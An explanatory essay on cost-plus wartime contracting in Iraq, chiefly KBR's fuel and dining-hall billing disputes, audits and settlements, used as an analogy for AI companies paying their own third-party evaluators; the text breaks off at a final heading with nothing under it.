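# Cost-plus contracting in Iraq and the outsourcing of AI evaluation

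## What is a cost-plus contract, and who checks the bill?

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. US purchasing rules call this a cost-reimbursement contract. The government uses it when nobody can predict what a job will require, which is common in war. Around the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the US Army bought meals, laundry, fuel and oil-field repairs on these terms from KBR, then a subsidiary of the oil-services company Halliburton. Government auditors later challenged large parts of the bill. By February 2006, they had questioned or found no support for $3.5 billion in costs across all contractors in Iraq, according to *Iraq Contract Costs* (2006), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

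AI companies now also buy a service that is hard to specify in advance when they bring in third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a company's models or review its safety practices. Some are businesses paid by the company they assess. How far the Iraq experience applies to that arrangement depends first on how the Iraq contracts worked and who could refuse a payment.

### The types of contract

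The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. The government rewrote the FAR's part on contract types in 2026, as part of the *FAR Overhaul*, but the basic types predate the rewrite.

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the buyer and the contractor agree on a price at the start, and the contractor's actual costs do not change it. The contractor keeps the difference if the work costs less than the price and takes the loss if it costs more. This suits work that the buyer can describe clearly and whose risks are small or predictable.

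A time-and-materials contract sets an hourly rate, including overhead and profit, for each kind of labour and reimburses the contractor for materials at cost. Officials may use it only when they cannot estimate how much work the job needs or how long it will last. Because the contractor earns nothing extra by working efficiently, the FAR requires the government to monitor the work and set a ceiling price.

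Cost-plus contracts come in several forms. In a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the fee is agreed at the outset and can change if the work changes, but not if the work costs more or less than expected. This form is the standard choice for research, since researchers can rarely promise a result at a set price. A cost-plus-award-fee contract is meant for work too complex or uncertain for measurable targets. It may include a small base fee, and it adds an award fee whose size the government alone decides after judging the contractor's performance. Under the current rules, a contractor whose overall performance is below satisfactory gets no award fee.

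Federal law bans one further form, the cost-plus-percentage-of-cost contract, in which the fee is a set share of whatever the contractor spends. The reason for the ban is that the contractor earns more by spending more. If both sides expect a job to cost $100 million and it ends up costing $120 million, the fee is also 20 percent higher than expected.

| Contract | Buyer pays | Contractor's profit or loss |
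|---|---|---|
| Firm-fixed-price, at $107 million | $107 million | Loss of $13 million |
| Time-and-materials | Hours at the agreed rates plus materials, up to the ceiling | Grows with the hours, up to the ceiling |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee, fee of $7 million | $127 million | $7 million |
| Cost-plus-award-fee, base fee of $2 million and up to $5 million more | $122–127 million | $2–7 million |
| Cost-plus-percentage-of-cost, at 7 percent (banned) | $128.4 million | $8.4 million |

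The cost-plus rows apply only if the government has agreed to fund the overrun. A cost-plus contract includes an estimate of the total cost, and a contractor that exceeds it without approval may not be reimbursed for the excess. The contractor is only required to make its best efforts, and may stop work once it has spent the estimated amount.

Urgent work often begins before the two sides have agreed on the scope, the estimated cost and the fee. A letter contract allows this, and the work is called undefinitized until they agree. The current rules require a full agreement within 180 days or before 40 percent of the work is complete, whichever comes first, with extensions in extreme cases. Until then, the rules normally limit the government's liability to half the estimated cost.

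The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of April 30, makes fixed price the default and requires the head of the Pentagon or a delegate to approve other types of contract, including cost-plus, above $100 million. The approval rule exempts research and development. It also exempts contingency operations, the legal category that covers deployments like the one in Iraq, so a wartime support contract of the kind KBR held would not need that approval today.

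### The two Iraq contracts

Press coverage used the names Halliburton and KBR almost interchangeably, as in Defense Industry Daily's *Halliburton/KBR Contracts Under Fire from Congress, DCAA*. KBR, short for Kellogg Brown & Root, did the work, most of it under two contracts.

The larger undertaking was troop support. The Army's Logistics Civil Augmentation Program (LOGCAP) uses civilian contractors to supply and house soldiers in the field; the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Logistical Support Contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan* traces it to 1985. The Army awarded the third contract, LOGCAP III, in December 2001. It was an umbrella contract with an award fee, and the Army ordered work under it through individual task orders. In *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc. v. The United States*, a case about the cost of dining halls, Judge Miller (2012) described how far the work outgrew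 the plan. KBR had to be ready to support up to 50,000 troops at no more than eight camps for six months. The main task order for Iraq grew to cover fifty-six sites, where KBR managed more than 25,000 workers through its subcontractors. In the summer of 2003 the Army revised its description of that work several times within weeks, so a fixed price agreed in June would no longer have matched the work by August.

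The Army Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction arm, ran the second contract, Restore Iraqi Oil. It awarded the contract to KBR in March 2003 and issued ten task orders worth about $2.5 billion. Half of the orders were for importing and distributing fuel, and the rest covered planning, oil fires, repairs and lodging. GAO's *Defense Contract Management* (2007) reports that KBR received its costs plus a base fee of 2 percent and an award fee of up to 5 percent.

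Those percentages were lawful, despite resembling the banned form, because they applied to a negotiated cost estimate rather than to whatever KBR spent. The difference matters in practice only if the two sides negotiate the estimate before KBR spends the money.

### What makes a cost allowable

Under *31.201-2 Determining allowability* (2026), the current FAR text, a contractor's spending counts as a "cost" in these contracts only if it passes five tests. It must be reasonable and allocable, and it must comply with accounting standards, the terms of the contract and the FAR's own limits on particular kinds of expense. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2002), from the period of the Iraq contracts, had the same five but worded them more loosely, as factors to consider.

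A cost is reasonable if a prudent person running a competitive business would have paid no more. It is allocable to a contract in proportion to the benefit the contract received from it. If two contracts share a rented generator equally, each should be charged half the rent. The FAR also rules out some costs of any size, such as money set aside for contingencies that have not happened. The contractor must keep records proving that its costs meet these requirements.

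In a war, most of the trouble comes from deciding whether a cost is reasonable, because there may be no competitive business nearby to compare with. It is hard to say, for example, what a prudent person would pay for a generator that has to arrive at a desert camp by Friday.

### One invoice, from voucher to settlement

Suppose a contractor runs an Army camp on cost-plus terms and sends the government an invoice, called a voucher, for $10 million in costs, not counting its fee. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), the Pentagon body that audits contractors' costs, checks the voucher. It also advises contracting officers, the officials who can bind the government to a contract.

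The first check is quick. According to DCAA's Contract Audit Manual (2025), the payment system sends auditors the high-risk vouchers, including the first one under every new order, and a sample of the rest. The others go straight to the payment office. An auditor who receives a voucher has five working days to recommend payment or send it back. The auditor only compares the amounts with the terms of the contract, which DCAA says "does not constitute an audit". Contractors depend on this cash, and on service contracts the government owes interest if it takes more than 30 days to pay. So the contractor gets its $10 million, but the payment is provisional, and the government can reclaim any part of it until final settlement.

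The real audit comes later, when DCAA examines the contractor's costs for the whole year. In this case, the auditor finds that the contractor paid $1 million more for generators than other suppliers were quoting, and reports that $1 million as a questioned cost, meaning one the auditor thinks the government should not pay. The contractor also billed $500,000 of wages without timesheets. The auditor reports this as an unsupported cost, because the wages may be proper but the evidence is missing. DCAA gives no opinion on unsupported costs and, as GAO found, does not track what happens to them.

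To withhold payment over either finding, the auditor has to talk to the contractor, alert the contracting officer, and then issue a notice called Form 1. The auditor can use the form to suspend a cost until the contractor finds the records, or to disapprove it. In this case the auditor suspends the wages and disapproves the generator money, and the government deducts $1.5 million from the contractor's next voucher. The contractor then finds timesheets for $400,000 of the wages, so the auditor releases that sum and disapproves the remaining $100,000.

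The contracting officer makes the final decision on which costs are allowable (DoD Inspector General, 2021). The officer doesn't have to follow DCAA's advice, but should record on file the reasons for rejecting a significant recommendation. In our example, the officer accepts that the Army needed the generators within days and allows $700,000 of the $1 million. The officer refuses the other $300,000 and the $100,000 of wages. This $400,000 is the disallowed cost, the amount the government finally refuses to pay. The contractor can still appeal to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims.

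| Stage | Who acts | Net payment on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional payment | DCAA (quick check, if selected) and the paying office | $10.0 million |
| Form 1: $1 million disapproved, $500,000 suspended | DCAA | $8.5 million |
| Timesheets found for $400,000 | Contractor, then DCAA | $8.9 million |
| Decision: $700,000 allowed, $400,000 disallowed | Contracting officer | $9.6 million |

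The officer can also pay a doubtful cost but leave it out of the base for calculating the fee, as officers in Iraq often did. With a fee of 3 percent, the contractor would keep the $700,000 but lose $21,000 in fees.

Final settlement can be years away. Once the work is over and the two sides have settled the overhead rates for every year, the contractor has 120 days to submit a completion voucher. The contracting officer approves this one, and DCAA can view it but not act on it. The government aims to close such a contract within 36 months of the work ending. It is trying to go faster, and the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) credits a more selective use of audits with saving months on lower-risk settlements.

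A headline about "questioned" millions reports an auditor's advice at an early stage, and the money may not have been billed or paid. DCAA also audits contractors' proposals so that contracting officers can use its findings in negotiations, and more than three-quarters of the Iraq audits with questioned or unsupported costs were audits of proposals.

### Two dangers when the product is a safety judgement

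The government bought meals and fuel from KBR, whereas an AI company that hires its own evaluator buys a judgement about its own product. This is the client-pays model, in which the organisation being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. It can go wrong in two ways.

One danger is inflated effort, where the evaluator bills for, or claims credit for, more work than it did or the task needed. If an evaluator bills 400 hours for tests that took 250, the AI company pays for 150 hours it never received. Outsiders who judge the testing's thoroughness by its hours are misled too. This is the danger that resembles Iraq, where the loss from an inflated bill fell on US taxpayers and, for much of the imported fuel, on the Development Fund for Iraq, which held Iraqi oil revenue.

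The other is overstated safety, which means reporting that a system is safer, or better tested, than the evidence supports. The same evaluator could bill exactly 250 hours and still call a model safe against a kind of misuse it had barely tested for. An auditor checking the evaluator's timesheets would find no cost to question. The harm would fall on people outside the contract, such as the model's users, governments that rely on the report, and anyone the model injures. Until something goes wrong, the AI company may be glad of the report, whereas in the first case it had every reason to complain about the bill.

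## What did auditors find in Halliburton and KBR's Iraq bills, and how much was recovered?

Auditors challenged several hundred million dollars of KBR's Iraq costs, and the government recovered much less. In the biggest dispute, over fuel, the government paid more than 95% of the costs auditors had questioned. It kept just over a quarter of the money it had withheld for dining halls, and most of the money in two smaller dining disputes that went to trial. The disputes were mainly about whether KBR had overpaid its suppliers, and very little of the money involved proven fraud.

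### Fuel from Kuwait

In May 2003 US officials expected fuel shortages in Iraq, and the Army Corps of Engineers told KBR to import petrol, kerosene and cooking gas under the Restore Iraqi Oil contract. The Corps initially expected the job to last 21 days, but it lasted many months. KBR bought fuel in Turkey, Jordan and Kuwait. It settled prices with its Kuwaiti supplier, Altanmia, in only a few days.

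Pentagon officials first publicly raised concerns that December. *Defense Auditors Investigate Potential KBR Overcharges* (Kozaryn, 2003) reported that KBR was charging $2.27 a gallon for petrol from Kuwait, while another contractor charged $1.18 for petrol from Turkey. Altanmia, the Kuwaiti supplier, had delivered 56.6 million gallons by the end of September, so the difference came to about $61 million. The comparison was rough because the fuel was bought in different countries and hauled over different roads. The auditors' firmer complaint was that KBR had not properly evaluated the price before hiring Altanmia. Officials added that KBR had not benefited and that the $61 million seemed to have gone to the supplier.

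Eight days after that announcement, the Corps's commanding general exempted Altanmia from the requirement to supply cost and pricing data. Without that data, the auditors needed another way to judge Altanmia's prices. In the spring of 2004, the Defense Energy Support Center (DESC), which buys fuel for the Pentagon, took over the imports. DESC hired Altanmia for the trucking and bought petrol from the Kuwait Petroleum Company. The auditors could now compare what KBR and DESC had paid to bring fuel from the same country with the same haulier.

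The Defense Contract Audit Agency's *Report on Audit of Proposal for Restore Iraqi Oil Task Order* (2004) covers the largest fuel order. KBR had proposed $875.3 million, and the auditors questioned $108.4 million of it, including $62.0 million based on DESC's prices. They accepted that KBR had worked under extreme pressure in May 2003, but objected that it kept using the prices it had agreed to then for 229 days. They thought KBR should have documented a fair price within 30 to 90 days of the emergency easing. They found only two renegotiations, both about transport.

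A further $16.8 million concerned KBR's fixed-price subcontracts with Turkish suppliers. When the market price of fuel rose, the suppliers asked for more money. KBR agreed and backdated the increase, although the subcontracts did not provide for one.

KBR's records were also poor. It claimed $252.8 million for Kuwaiti petrol and kerosene, but its supporting schedule totaled $225.6 million. It also listed $27.5 million for transporting $82,100 worth of liquefied petroleum gas, which the auditors called "illogical". Bad bookkeeping could explain that mismatch as easily as an excessive price could. In June 2004 the auditors asked the Corps whether Turkey and Jordan could have supplied enough fuel to make the more expensive Kuwaiti imports unnecessary, and by October the Corps had not replied.

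Halliburton denied wrongdoing. It blamed the restrictions it worked under and the difficulty of getting shipments into Iraq, according to Defense Industry Daily. The Corps's contracting officer partly agreed. He said that the Kuwaiti subcontractor had seen Iraq as a dangerous place to work, and that the Corps had funded the imports in short instalments, so KBR could offer only short subcontracts. Corps officials also said that KBR had tried several times to lower the price through competition. DESC's own officials had doubts about the comparison, because they had been able to offer longer contracts and had inherited a transport operation whose start-up costs KBR's contract had already covered. Some of the price gap therefore reflected real differences in the job, although nobody calculated how much.

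GAO found that DCAA questioned $221 million in its final audits of all ten task orders. Nearly 80 percent of this related to fuel, including $139 million questioned by comparing fuel prices with DESC's. Some earlier figures had come down, including the amount questioned on the largest fuel order, which fell from $108.4 million to $84.4 million.

The contracting officer rejected less than $10 million of the $221 million, including about $4 million for leased diesel trucks that nobody had used. He paid nearly half with the usual fee, including the Turkish price increases, which DCAA itself had left out of the reductions it calculated for the negotiations. He also paid most of the rest, mainly the remaining difference between KBR's Kuwaiti prices and DESC's, but excluded it from the sum on which KBR earned its fee. In all, he removed $112 million from that sum, which cost KBR about $5.8 million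 in fees. He gave heavy weight to the fact that KBR had already spent the money before the negotiations.

DCAA credits its audits with a larger saving of $26 million. About $17 million of this was for costs that KBR included in earlier proposals but withdrew after auditors objected. These costs never reached the final negotiation, so the figure of less than $10 million understates what the audits achieved. Even by DCAA's count, the savings came to only 11 percent of the questioned costs.

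Not all of the $221 million was questioned for overpricing. DCAA questioned $32.1 million on one oil-repair order mainly because of when KBR had obtained the contracting officer's consent, and it won no reduction there. A DCAA official who took part in the process told GAO that the contracting officer had done the best he could in the circumstances. GAO took no position on whether he should have paid.

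### Meals that nobody ate

The dining halls came under LOGCAP III, the Army's troop-support contract. By May 2003 soldiers in Iraq had been living mainly on packaged rations, and the Army wanted KBR to be ready to serve hot food to thousands of them by July 4. KBR hired subcontractors. Under the early subcontracts, they charged a daily price per person for either the number of soldiers the Army had told KBR to prepare for or the number who actually ate, whichever was higher.

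For example, if the price is $25 a day per diner and the Army forecasts 10,000 diners, the subcontractor charges $250,000 for the day. KBR passes on that bill even if only 8,000 people turn up, although their meals would come to $200,000. The actual gaps were similar in proportion. Tamimi, the subcontractor at Camp Anaconda, a very large base north of Baghdad, had about $170 million in unpaid invoices to KBR for meals at its various sites up to June 2004. The total would have been about $137 million if Tamimi had charged only for the soldiers who ate.

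DCAA wanted to pay only for soldiers who actually entered the dining halls, a standard that its critics and supporters came to call "boots through the door". It issued its first notice against the dining bills on February 14, 2004, and at the height of the dispute it was withholding more than $200 million. KBR replied that the Army had ordered a ready-made service at a fixed price, and that a subcontractor told to prepare for 10,000 soldiers had to build the kitchen and bring in the cooks regardless of how many soldiers came to eat.

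Both positions had some merit, because the cost of a generator doesn't depend on how many people eat, while the cost of food and paper plates does. Early in 2004 KBR switched to subcontracts that priced fixed and variable items separately. It also rebid the work, and in some cases got prices up to 40 percent lower. A drop that large suggests that many of the original rates had been too high, whichever headcount KBR used.

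In December 2003, Pentagon officials flagged a separate $67 million problem. KBR had proposed a price of about $220 million for running dining halls, although it had already awarded the subcontract for $67 million less. Kozaryn reported that a senior official blamed poor communication between KBR's field staff and its Houston head office, and called it an "egregious error" until proven otherwise.

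To settle the headcount dispute, the Army set up a special cost team. The team first tried to calculate what each dining hall should have cost, but gave up, partly because nobody had kept headcounts for some sites and periods. It then built a statistical model that calculated the ratio of diners to hall capacity where records were good, and used that ratio to estimate the missing headcounts. KBR pressed the team to allow for fixed costs as well. The Army official who led the work later testified that the model gave a good result for Iraq as a whole but was less reliable for individual sites.

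On March 31, 2005, the Army and KBR agreed to cut $55 million from KBR's bill, just under 5 percent of the roughly $1.18 billion in subcontract costs under discussion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon and Firm Resolve Dispute* (2005), the Army kept $55.1 million of about $200 million in withheld payments and would pay KBR about $1.8 billion for food service in Iraq and Kuwait. The agreement also converted the dining work it covered into a fixed-price contract, which closed those costs to further audit.

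The $55 million was negotiated with the help of a model and does not measure the value of the uneaten meals. On Tamimi's invoices alone, the difference in cost between forecast and actual diners was about $33 million. KBR and Tamimi roughly split that difference by agreeing on the actual headcount plus 12 percent. At a U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker complained that the Pentagon had reimbursed almost the whole cost of meals that nobody had prepared or served.

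### Two dining disputes at trial

The settlement did not cover Tamimi's work at Camp Anaconda from July to December 2004, and DCAA kept questioning the price. Its final audit compared Anaconda's $24.15 per person per day with an average of $8.83 at eight other dining halls.

KBR argued that no other site was comparable to Anaconda. Anaconda had four dining halls and came under fire so often that soldiers called it "Mortaritaville", and attackers had captured and killed drivers on the supply convoys. KBR also found mistakes in the auditors' first comparison, which made Anaconda look more expensive than it was by using actual headcounts for Anaconda but forecast headcounts for the other sites. When KBR redid the calculation with four of the original sites, the excess came to only about $876,000.

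The auditors' own figure varied almost as much. It was $44.8 million in July 2006. By February 2007 one auditor had recalculated it two ways, getting $5.1 million and $1.6 million. That April a regional director said that the audit had dragged on for a year and that "we need to put something out on the street". The final audit, in December 2007, put the unreasonable costs at $39.9 million, and DCAA suspended $41.1 million, including the fee. Even a questioned cost stated to the dollar can depend heavily on which dining halls the auditor compares.

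KBR sued for the money in the Court of Federal Claims. In May 2012 Judge Miller awarded it $11.8 million plus interest, which left the government with about $29 million. The evidence suggested that KBR had bargained poorly. In an open competition in July 2004, Tamimi had offered to do the work for about $9.1 million a month, compared with about $13.1 million under its existing deal with KBR. Tamimi said the lower offer left out the cost of the buildings, but KBR's own staff had struggled to justify the higher price.

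KBR then sent one employee, without an analyst, to negotiate with Tamimi. She thought her position was weak because Tamimi could walk out and leave the troops without food. She did not know how much money KBR was withholding from Tamimi, which was $76.6 million by December 19. She won a further $22.7 million in discounts for March to December, but Miller found that she had neither appreciated nor used KBR's leverage.

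The second trial concerned a smaller site near Mosul. In June 2004 the Army raised the number of soldiers KBR had to prepare to feed from 2,573 to more than 6,200, and asked for a reinforced concrete dining hall instead of a prefabricated metal one. The subcontractor's monthly price almost tripled, to about $2.6 million. A KBR administrator justified the increase by doubling both the number of diners and the price per diner, which would have made a fourfold increase look reasonable. His managers approved the calculation without noticing the double counting. In her September 2012 ruling, Judge Miller described their review as "little more than a rubber stamp".

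DCAA had questioned $12.5 million of these costs. Miller found $8.3 million unreasonable and allowed the other $4.2 million. She also allowed the separate cost of leasing the concrete building, because it was not significantly more expensive than two comparable buildings and KBR had arranged it in a hurry on the Army's orders. KBR won a smaller claim of about $700,000 at another site, where more soldiers had arrived than the subcontract provided for. Miller accepted wartime conditions as a justification where they explained a cost, but not for a basic arithmetic error.

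Arguments over the dining halls continued until at least 2018, when the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA), a tribunal for contract disputes, rejected KBR's appeal over another dining subcontract. Law360's *KBR Owes Army $12M For LOGCAP Subcontract Overcharge* appears to cover the same case and reports that KBR had to repay just under $12 million.

### Armed guards and kickbacks

The dispute over armed security was mainly about whether the contract allowed it, rather than its price. In an April 2010 press release, *U.S. Sues Kellogg, Brown & Root for Alleged False Claims Act Violations*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that KBR had billed the Army for private armed guards that the LOGCAP III contract did not permit. KBR and some 33 of its subcontractors allegedly used such guards at times between 2003 and 2006. The government said that KBR had not obtained the Army's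 authorisation to arm its subcontractors and had allowed the use of security firms not registered with Iraq's interior ministry. The subcontractors were supposed to travel only in military convoys.

The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money, so it had to show more than that the cost was unallowable. It alleged that KBR's managers had considered private guards unacceptable, worried that the Army would refuse to pay for them, and billed for them anyway. On this theory, a bill could be false even if the guards had turned up every day and charged a fair rate. The Justice Department named no sum when it announced the suit, and its allegations alone do not show that KBR owed the government anything.

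The evidence is stronger in the kickback cases, which concern payments from subcontractors to KBR employees in return for favourable treatment. At the first dining trial, the court heard that a Tamimi executive had cultivated KBR's regional food service manager by paying for trips to Dubai and Jordan and giving him spending money. The executive later gave the manager $20,000 in cash to look into opening a restaurant in the United States. The manager's deputy took a share of the cash from the Dubai trip.

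Miller held KBR liable for $38,000, the total value of the kickbacks. The government wanted much more, arguing that the payments amounted to fraud in the award of the contracts, but Miller found no convincing evidence that the kickbacks had won Tamimi the work. Tamimi was already feeding soldiers at Anaconda, and Army officials had considered giving it every dining hall in Iraq. An expert witness for the government said that corruption would tend to push prices up, but conceded that nobody could calculate an exact amount.

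Another case, over KBR's subcontracts with two local companies, La Nouvelle and First Kuwaiti, began when a whistleblower sued in 2006. KBR settled it on June 14, 2022, almost two decades after most of the events (Willkie, 2022). According to the U.S. Department of Justice, KBR paid $12 million, on top of $1.67 million it had already repaid, to resolve claims involving kickbacks, false bills and breach of contract.

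According to the government's account in the U.S. Department of Justice's settlement agreement, a KBR employee sought bids for cleaning services at a camp in Kuwait in November 2002. The construction magazine ENR reports that the employee allegedly awarded a subcontract to First Kuwaiti, the highest bidder, at a price that included the cost of his kickback. KBR paid the inflated price and charged it to the government. When the work ended in January 2004, KBR owed First Kuwaiti about $177,000 but paid more than $2.6 million. The government settled these claims without having to prove them at trial.

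KBR's largest settlement concerned how it bought and managed materials and equipment in Iraq between 2007 and 2011, not kickbacks. KBR agreed to pay $108.75 million to settle the suit, which was filed in 2011. About half of the money was restitution. KBR denied any liability, saying it had fulfilled its contract in a dangerous war zone and wanted to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

### From questioned costs to losses

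The gap between what auditors questioned and what the government kept varied a great deal from one dispute to the next.

| Dispute | Questioned or withheld | Refused or kept by the government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and oil repairs, ten task orders | $221 million | Under $10 million, plus $5.8 million in lower fees | Under 5%, before fees |
| Dining halls, 2005 settlement | About $200 million | $55 million | About 28% |
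| Camp Anaconda dining, July–December 2004 | $41.1 million | About $29 million | About 71% |
| Dining near Mosul, excluding the building lease | $12.5 million | $8.3 million | About 66% |

The last two rows show the results at trial, before any appeal. The government did much better at trial than in the negotiations, perhaps partly because KBR had to prove that its costs were reasonable. In the Mosul case, Miller stressed that the government did not have to prove them unreasonable. The trials show that a contractor could spend money in a war zone and fail to recover it, but two cases are too few to show that the Corps could have won as much on fuel, where its officials expected to lose in court.

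These sums also cover very different kinds of failure. The only kickbacks proven in court in these cases came to $38,000. KBR paid about $122 million in the two large settlements, but a settlement is not a finding of guilt, and KBR expressly denied liability for most of that sum. It lost money in the two dining trials because its prices were unreasonable, which can result from haste or poor bargaining without anyone lying.

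Overcharges are hardest to estimate when paperwork is missing. KBR could not match its fuel costs to its accounts, which could mean either that the Army was overpaying or that it got everything it paid for and KBR kept poor records.

LOGCAP III involved far more money than any of these disputes. By December 2008 the Army had paid $28.4 billion under the contract, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on Review of Army Decision Not to Withhold Funds* (2010). At the same hearing where they were told about the uneaten meals, U.S. senators also heard that KBR had ordered thousands of trailers under the contract from vendors who charged two to six times as much as the lowest bidders. The Pentagon reimbursed KBR for nearly all of that as well.

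The best-known estimate of money lost in the wars is larger, and it covers all contractors in both Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2011 the Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress created, estimated that the United States had lost between $31 billion and $60 billion to waste and fraud. Even the lower figure exceeds everything the Army had paid under LOGCAP III by the end of 2008, so the estimate cannot be a measure of KBR's overcharging. If a contractor put up a building at a fair price and the Army never used it, the money would count as waste, even though an auditor might find nothing wrong with the bill.

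## Why does paying a contractor its costs raise the bill?

Most of the money that auditors challenged had gone to KBR's suppliers, and KBR's contracts gave it little reason to bargain hard with them. One formula shows why:

payment = actual cost + base fee + s × (target cost − actual cost)

The target cost is what both sides expect the job to cost, and s is the contractor's share of any saving or overrun. When s = 0, the last term is zero and the contract is cost-plus. When s = 1, the actual cost cancels out, leaving a fixed price equal to the target cost plus the fee. Economists call s the "power" of the incentive, as in lecture slides from ISEG, a Lisbon business school.

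### A saving of $5 million

Suppose a job has a target cost of $100 million and a base fee of $7 million. The contractor could do the job for $95 million by rebidding its subcontracts and haggling over prices. That effort would cost the contractor $1 million that it cannot bill, perhaps because its best managers would have to neglect other customers.

| Contractor's share (s) | Its gain from the saving | Gain after the $1 million effort | Does it make the effort? | Buyer pays |
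|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost-plus) | $0 | −$1 million | No | $107 million |
| 0.1 | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million | No | $107 million |
| 0.5 | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | Yes | $104.5 million |
| 1 (fixed price) | $5 million | $4 million | Yes | $107 million |

The effort is worthwhile for the contractor only if s, its share of the $5 million, is above 0.2, because at 0.2 it receives exactly the $1 million it gives up. A share of 0.1 would bring it only $500,000, so it would have no reason to make the effort.

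The buyer pays $107 million at both ends of the table. Under cost-plus the $5 million is wasted, and under a fixed price the contractor keeps it. A fixed price saves the buyer money only if the price is lower, either because the buyer knew the job could cost less or because rival bidders undercut each other.

In Iraq both kinds of contract operated at once. KBR's dining subcontractors charged set rates, so they kept whatever they saved. The Army repaid KBR for those subcontracts and, as Miller noted, paid it a fee that depended on their cost. Subcontractors therefore had good reason to ask for high prices, and KBR had little to gain by refusing.

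In a July 2004 review of the military's support contracts, GAO reported that commanders who examined the contractor's work usually cut the bill. GAO put the savings at 18 percent of $48 million of work in Djibouti and 10 percent on a contract in the Balkans. In Kuwait, a change of food contractor saved 43 percent, or $31 million a year. These figures don't measure KBR's lack of effort alone, because commanders also looked at whether the troops needed so much service.

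### What KBR stood to earn

Under LOGCAP III, KBR received a base fee of 1 percent and could earn an award fee of up to 2 percent. On an order with an estimated cost of $100 million, the base fee was $1 million and the award fee was at most $2 million. The Restore Iraqi Oil contract had higher fees, with a base fee of 2 percent and an award fee of up to 5 percent.

An award fee can serve the same purpose as s, because the buyer can give a smaller award to a contractor that wastes money. But the same fee also has to reward quality and punctuality. On a $100 million order under LOGCAP III, an effort costing KBR $1 million would have paid off only if more than half of the award depended on cost control. Under KBR's Balkans contract with the Army, the award fee went up to 8 percent, so an eighth of the award would have covered the same effort on an order the same size.

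The Army barely used this incentive in Iraq. LOGCAP III required a board to assess KBR's performance every six months. Work began in 2002, but GAO found in July 2004 that the Army had never held a board. For Restore Iraqi Oil, the Corps held only one formal board, in July 2004, when KBR had finished nearly all the work. KBR learned its scores in January 2005.

GAO calculated that KBR received about $57 million in award fees on the oil contract, or 52 percent of the maximum. KBR earned 68 percent of the possible award on every fuel order, even though DCAA was disputing the price of the fuel. It earned only 4 percent on one repair order. Overall, the Corps rated the quality of KBR's work highly but rated it lower on keeping to schedule and business management.

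### Setting the fee after the money is spent

On the fuel orders, KBR's base fee and award fee together came to 5.4 percent of the negotiated cost estimate. If the two sides agree on an estimate of $100 million before work starts, the fee is $5.4 million whether the contractor spends $95 million or $110 million.

If the two sides negotiate afterwards, the "estimate" is largely a record of what the contractor has already spent. A contractor that spent $100 million still gets a fee of $5.4 million, but one that held its spending to $95 million gets only $5.13 million. Saving the $5 million took effort and reduced its fee by $270,000, so s in the formula is about −0.054. Undefinitized work therefore brings back the incentive of the banned percentage-of-cost contract.

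KBR finished the work on all ten Restore Iraqi Oil orders before it and the Corps agreed on terms. By June 2004, the Army and KBR had agreed on terms for only 13 of the 54 LOGCAP III orders that needed them. The largest order, for troop support across Iraq, had an estimated value of $3.9 billion. Its terms were due by December 2003, but the two sides did not start working on them until May 2004. The Air Force took an average of 23 days to agree on terms under its own support contract, though it was buying far less.

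GAO traced the delays on the oil contract to changing requirements, short-term funding and KBR's overstretched business systems, rather than to deliberate stalling. KBR's revenue had more than doubled between 2002 and 2004. Still, a contractor that earns a percentage of what it spends has no financial reason to hurry its paperwork. GAO noted that when officials agree on a price late, they are supposed to allow a smaller profit, because the contractor no longer carries much risk. GAO reported that by March 2005 the Army was working through the LOGCAP backlog and taking steps to hold award boards.

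A contractor loses about five cents in fee for each dollar it saves. This is a modest temptation not to save, and a contracting officer can remove it. The Corps did so when it excluded $112 million of KBR's costs from the fee calculation. KBR earned no fee on those costs but still recovered most of them, and it would have neither gained nor lost money by reducing the costs it recovered.

Late negotiation probably did more damage by weakening the government's hand. GAO compared audits of work that the two sides priced in advance with audits of work already done:

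| | Costs questioned | Removed or refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LOGCAP III order, negotiated before work began (three audits) | $204 million | $120 million | 59% |
| Work on which the contractor had already spent the money (five audits) | About $600 million | $38 million | 6% |

The gap overstates the benefit of negotiating early. The $120 million that officials cut from a proposal was only forecast spending, and on a cost-plus order the contractor may still spend the money and ask for it back. The order in the first row also dates from 2005, when both sides had almost two years' experience of what it cost to run the camps. Even so, a contractor has a reason to give way only before it has spent the money.

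### When overbilling pays

So far the contractor has been careless with real costs. It could also invent some. Overbilling pays when:

gain > chance of being caught × penalty

The penalty here means everything the contractor loses if caught, including the money it has to hand back.

Suppose a contractor on cost-plus terms bills $1 million for hours that nobody worked, and its chance of being caught is 11 percent, the share of questioned costs that DCAA counted as saved on the oil contract. If the contractor only has to return the $1 million, its expected loss is $110,000, so cheating pays. Cheating still pays if the contractor has to hand over three times the amount, because the expected loss is then $330,000. The penalty would have to exceed about $9.1 million for cheating to lose money on average.

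The 11 percent is only a stand-in. Auditors on the oil contract were mostly disputing prices, and it would be easier to refuse payment for a forged timesheet than for an expensive tanker of petrol. But perhaps nobody would ever check the timesheet. A contractor also risks losing future work, which could be worth far more than any fine. LOGCAP III, for example, had nine option years. That threat depends on the buyer's ability to replace the contractor, and the Army would have struggled to replace KBR in the middle of a war.

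The gain from inventing costs also depends on s, because each invented dollar raises the payment by 1 − s dollars. That is a full dollar under cost-plus (s = 0), 50 cents at s = 0.5, and nothing under a fixed price (s = 1).

A contractor gains much less from an overpriced subcontract than from a forged bill. If KBR overpaid a supplier by $1 million, the supplier kept the money and KBR gained at most its fee, or $54,000 at the rate on the fuel orders. A company with these incentives will tolerate high prices more readily than it will forge bills, which fits the Iraq record of large disputes over prices and little proven fraud. An employee who takes a kickback has different incentives, because he keeps the bribe and his employer can pass the inflated price on to the government.

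### Why buyers still pay costs

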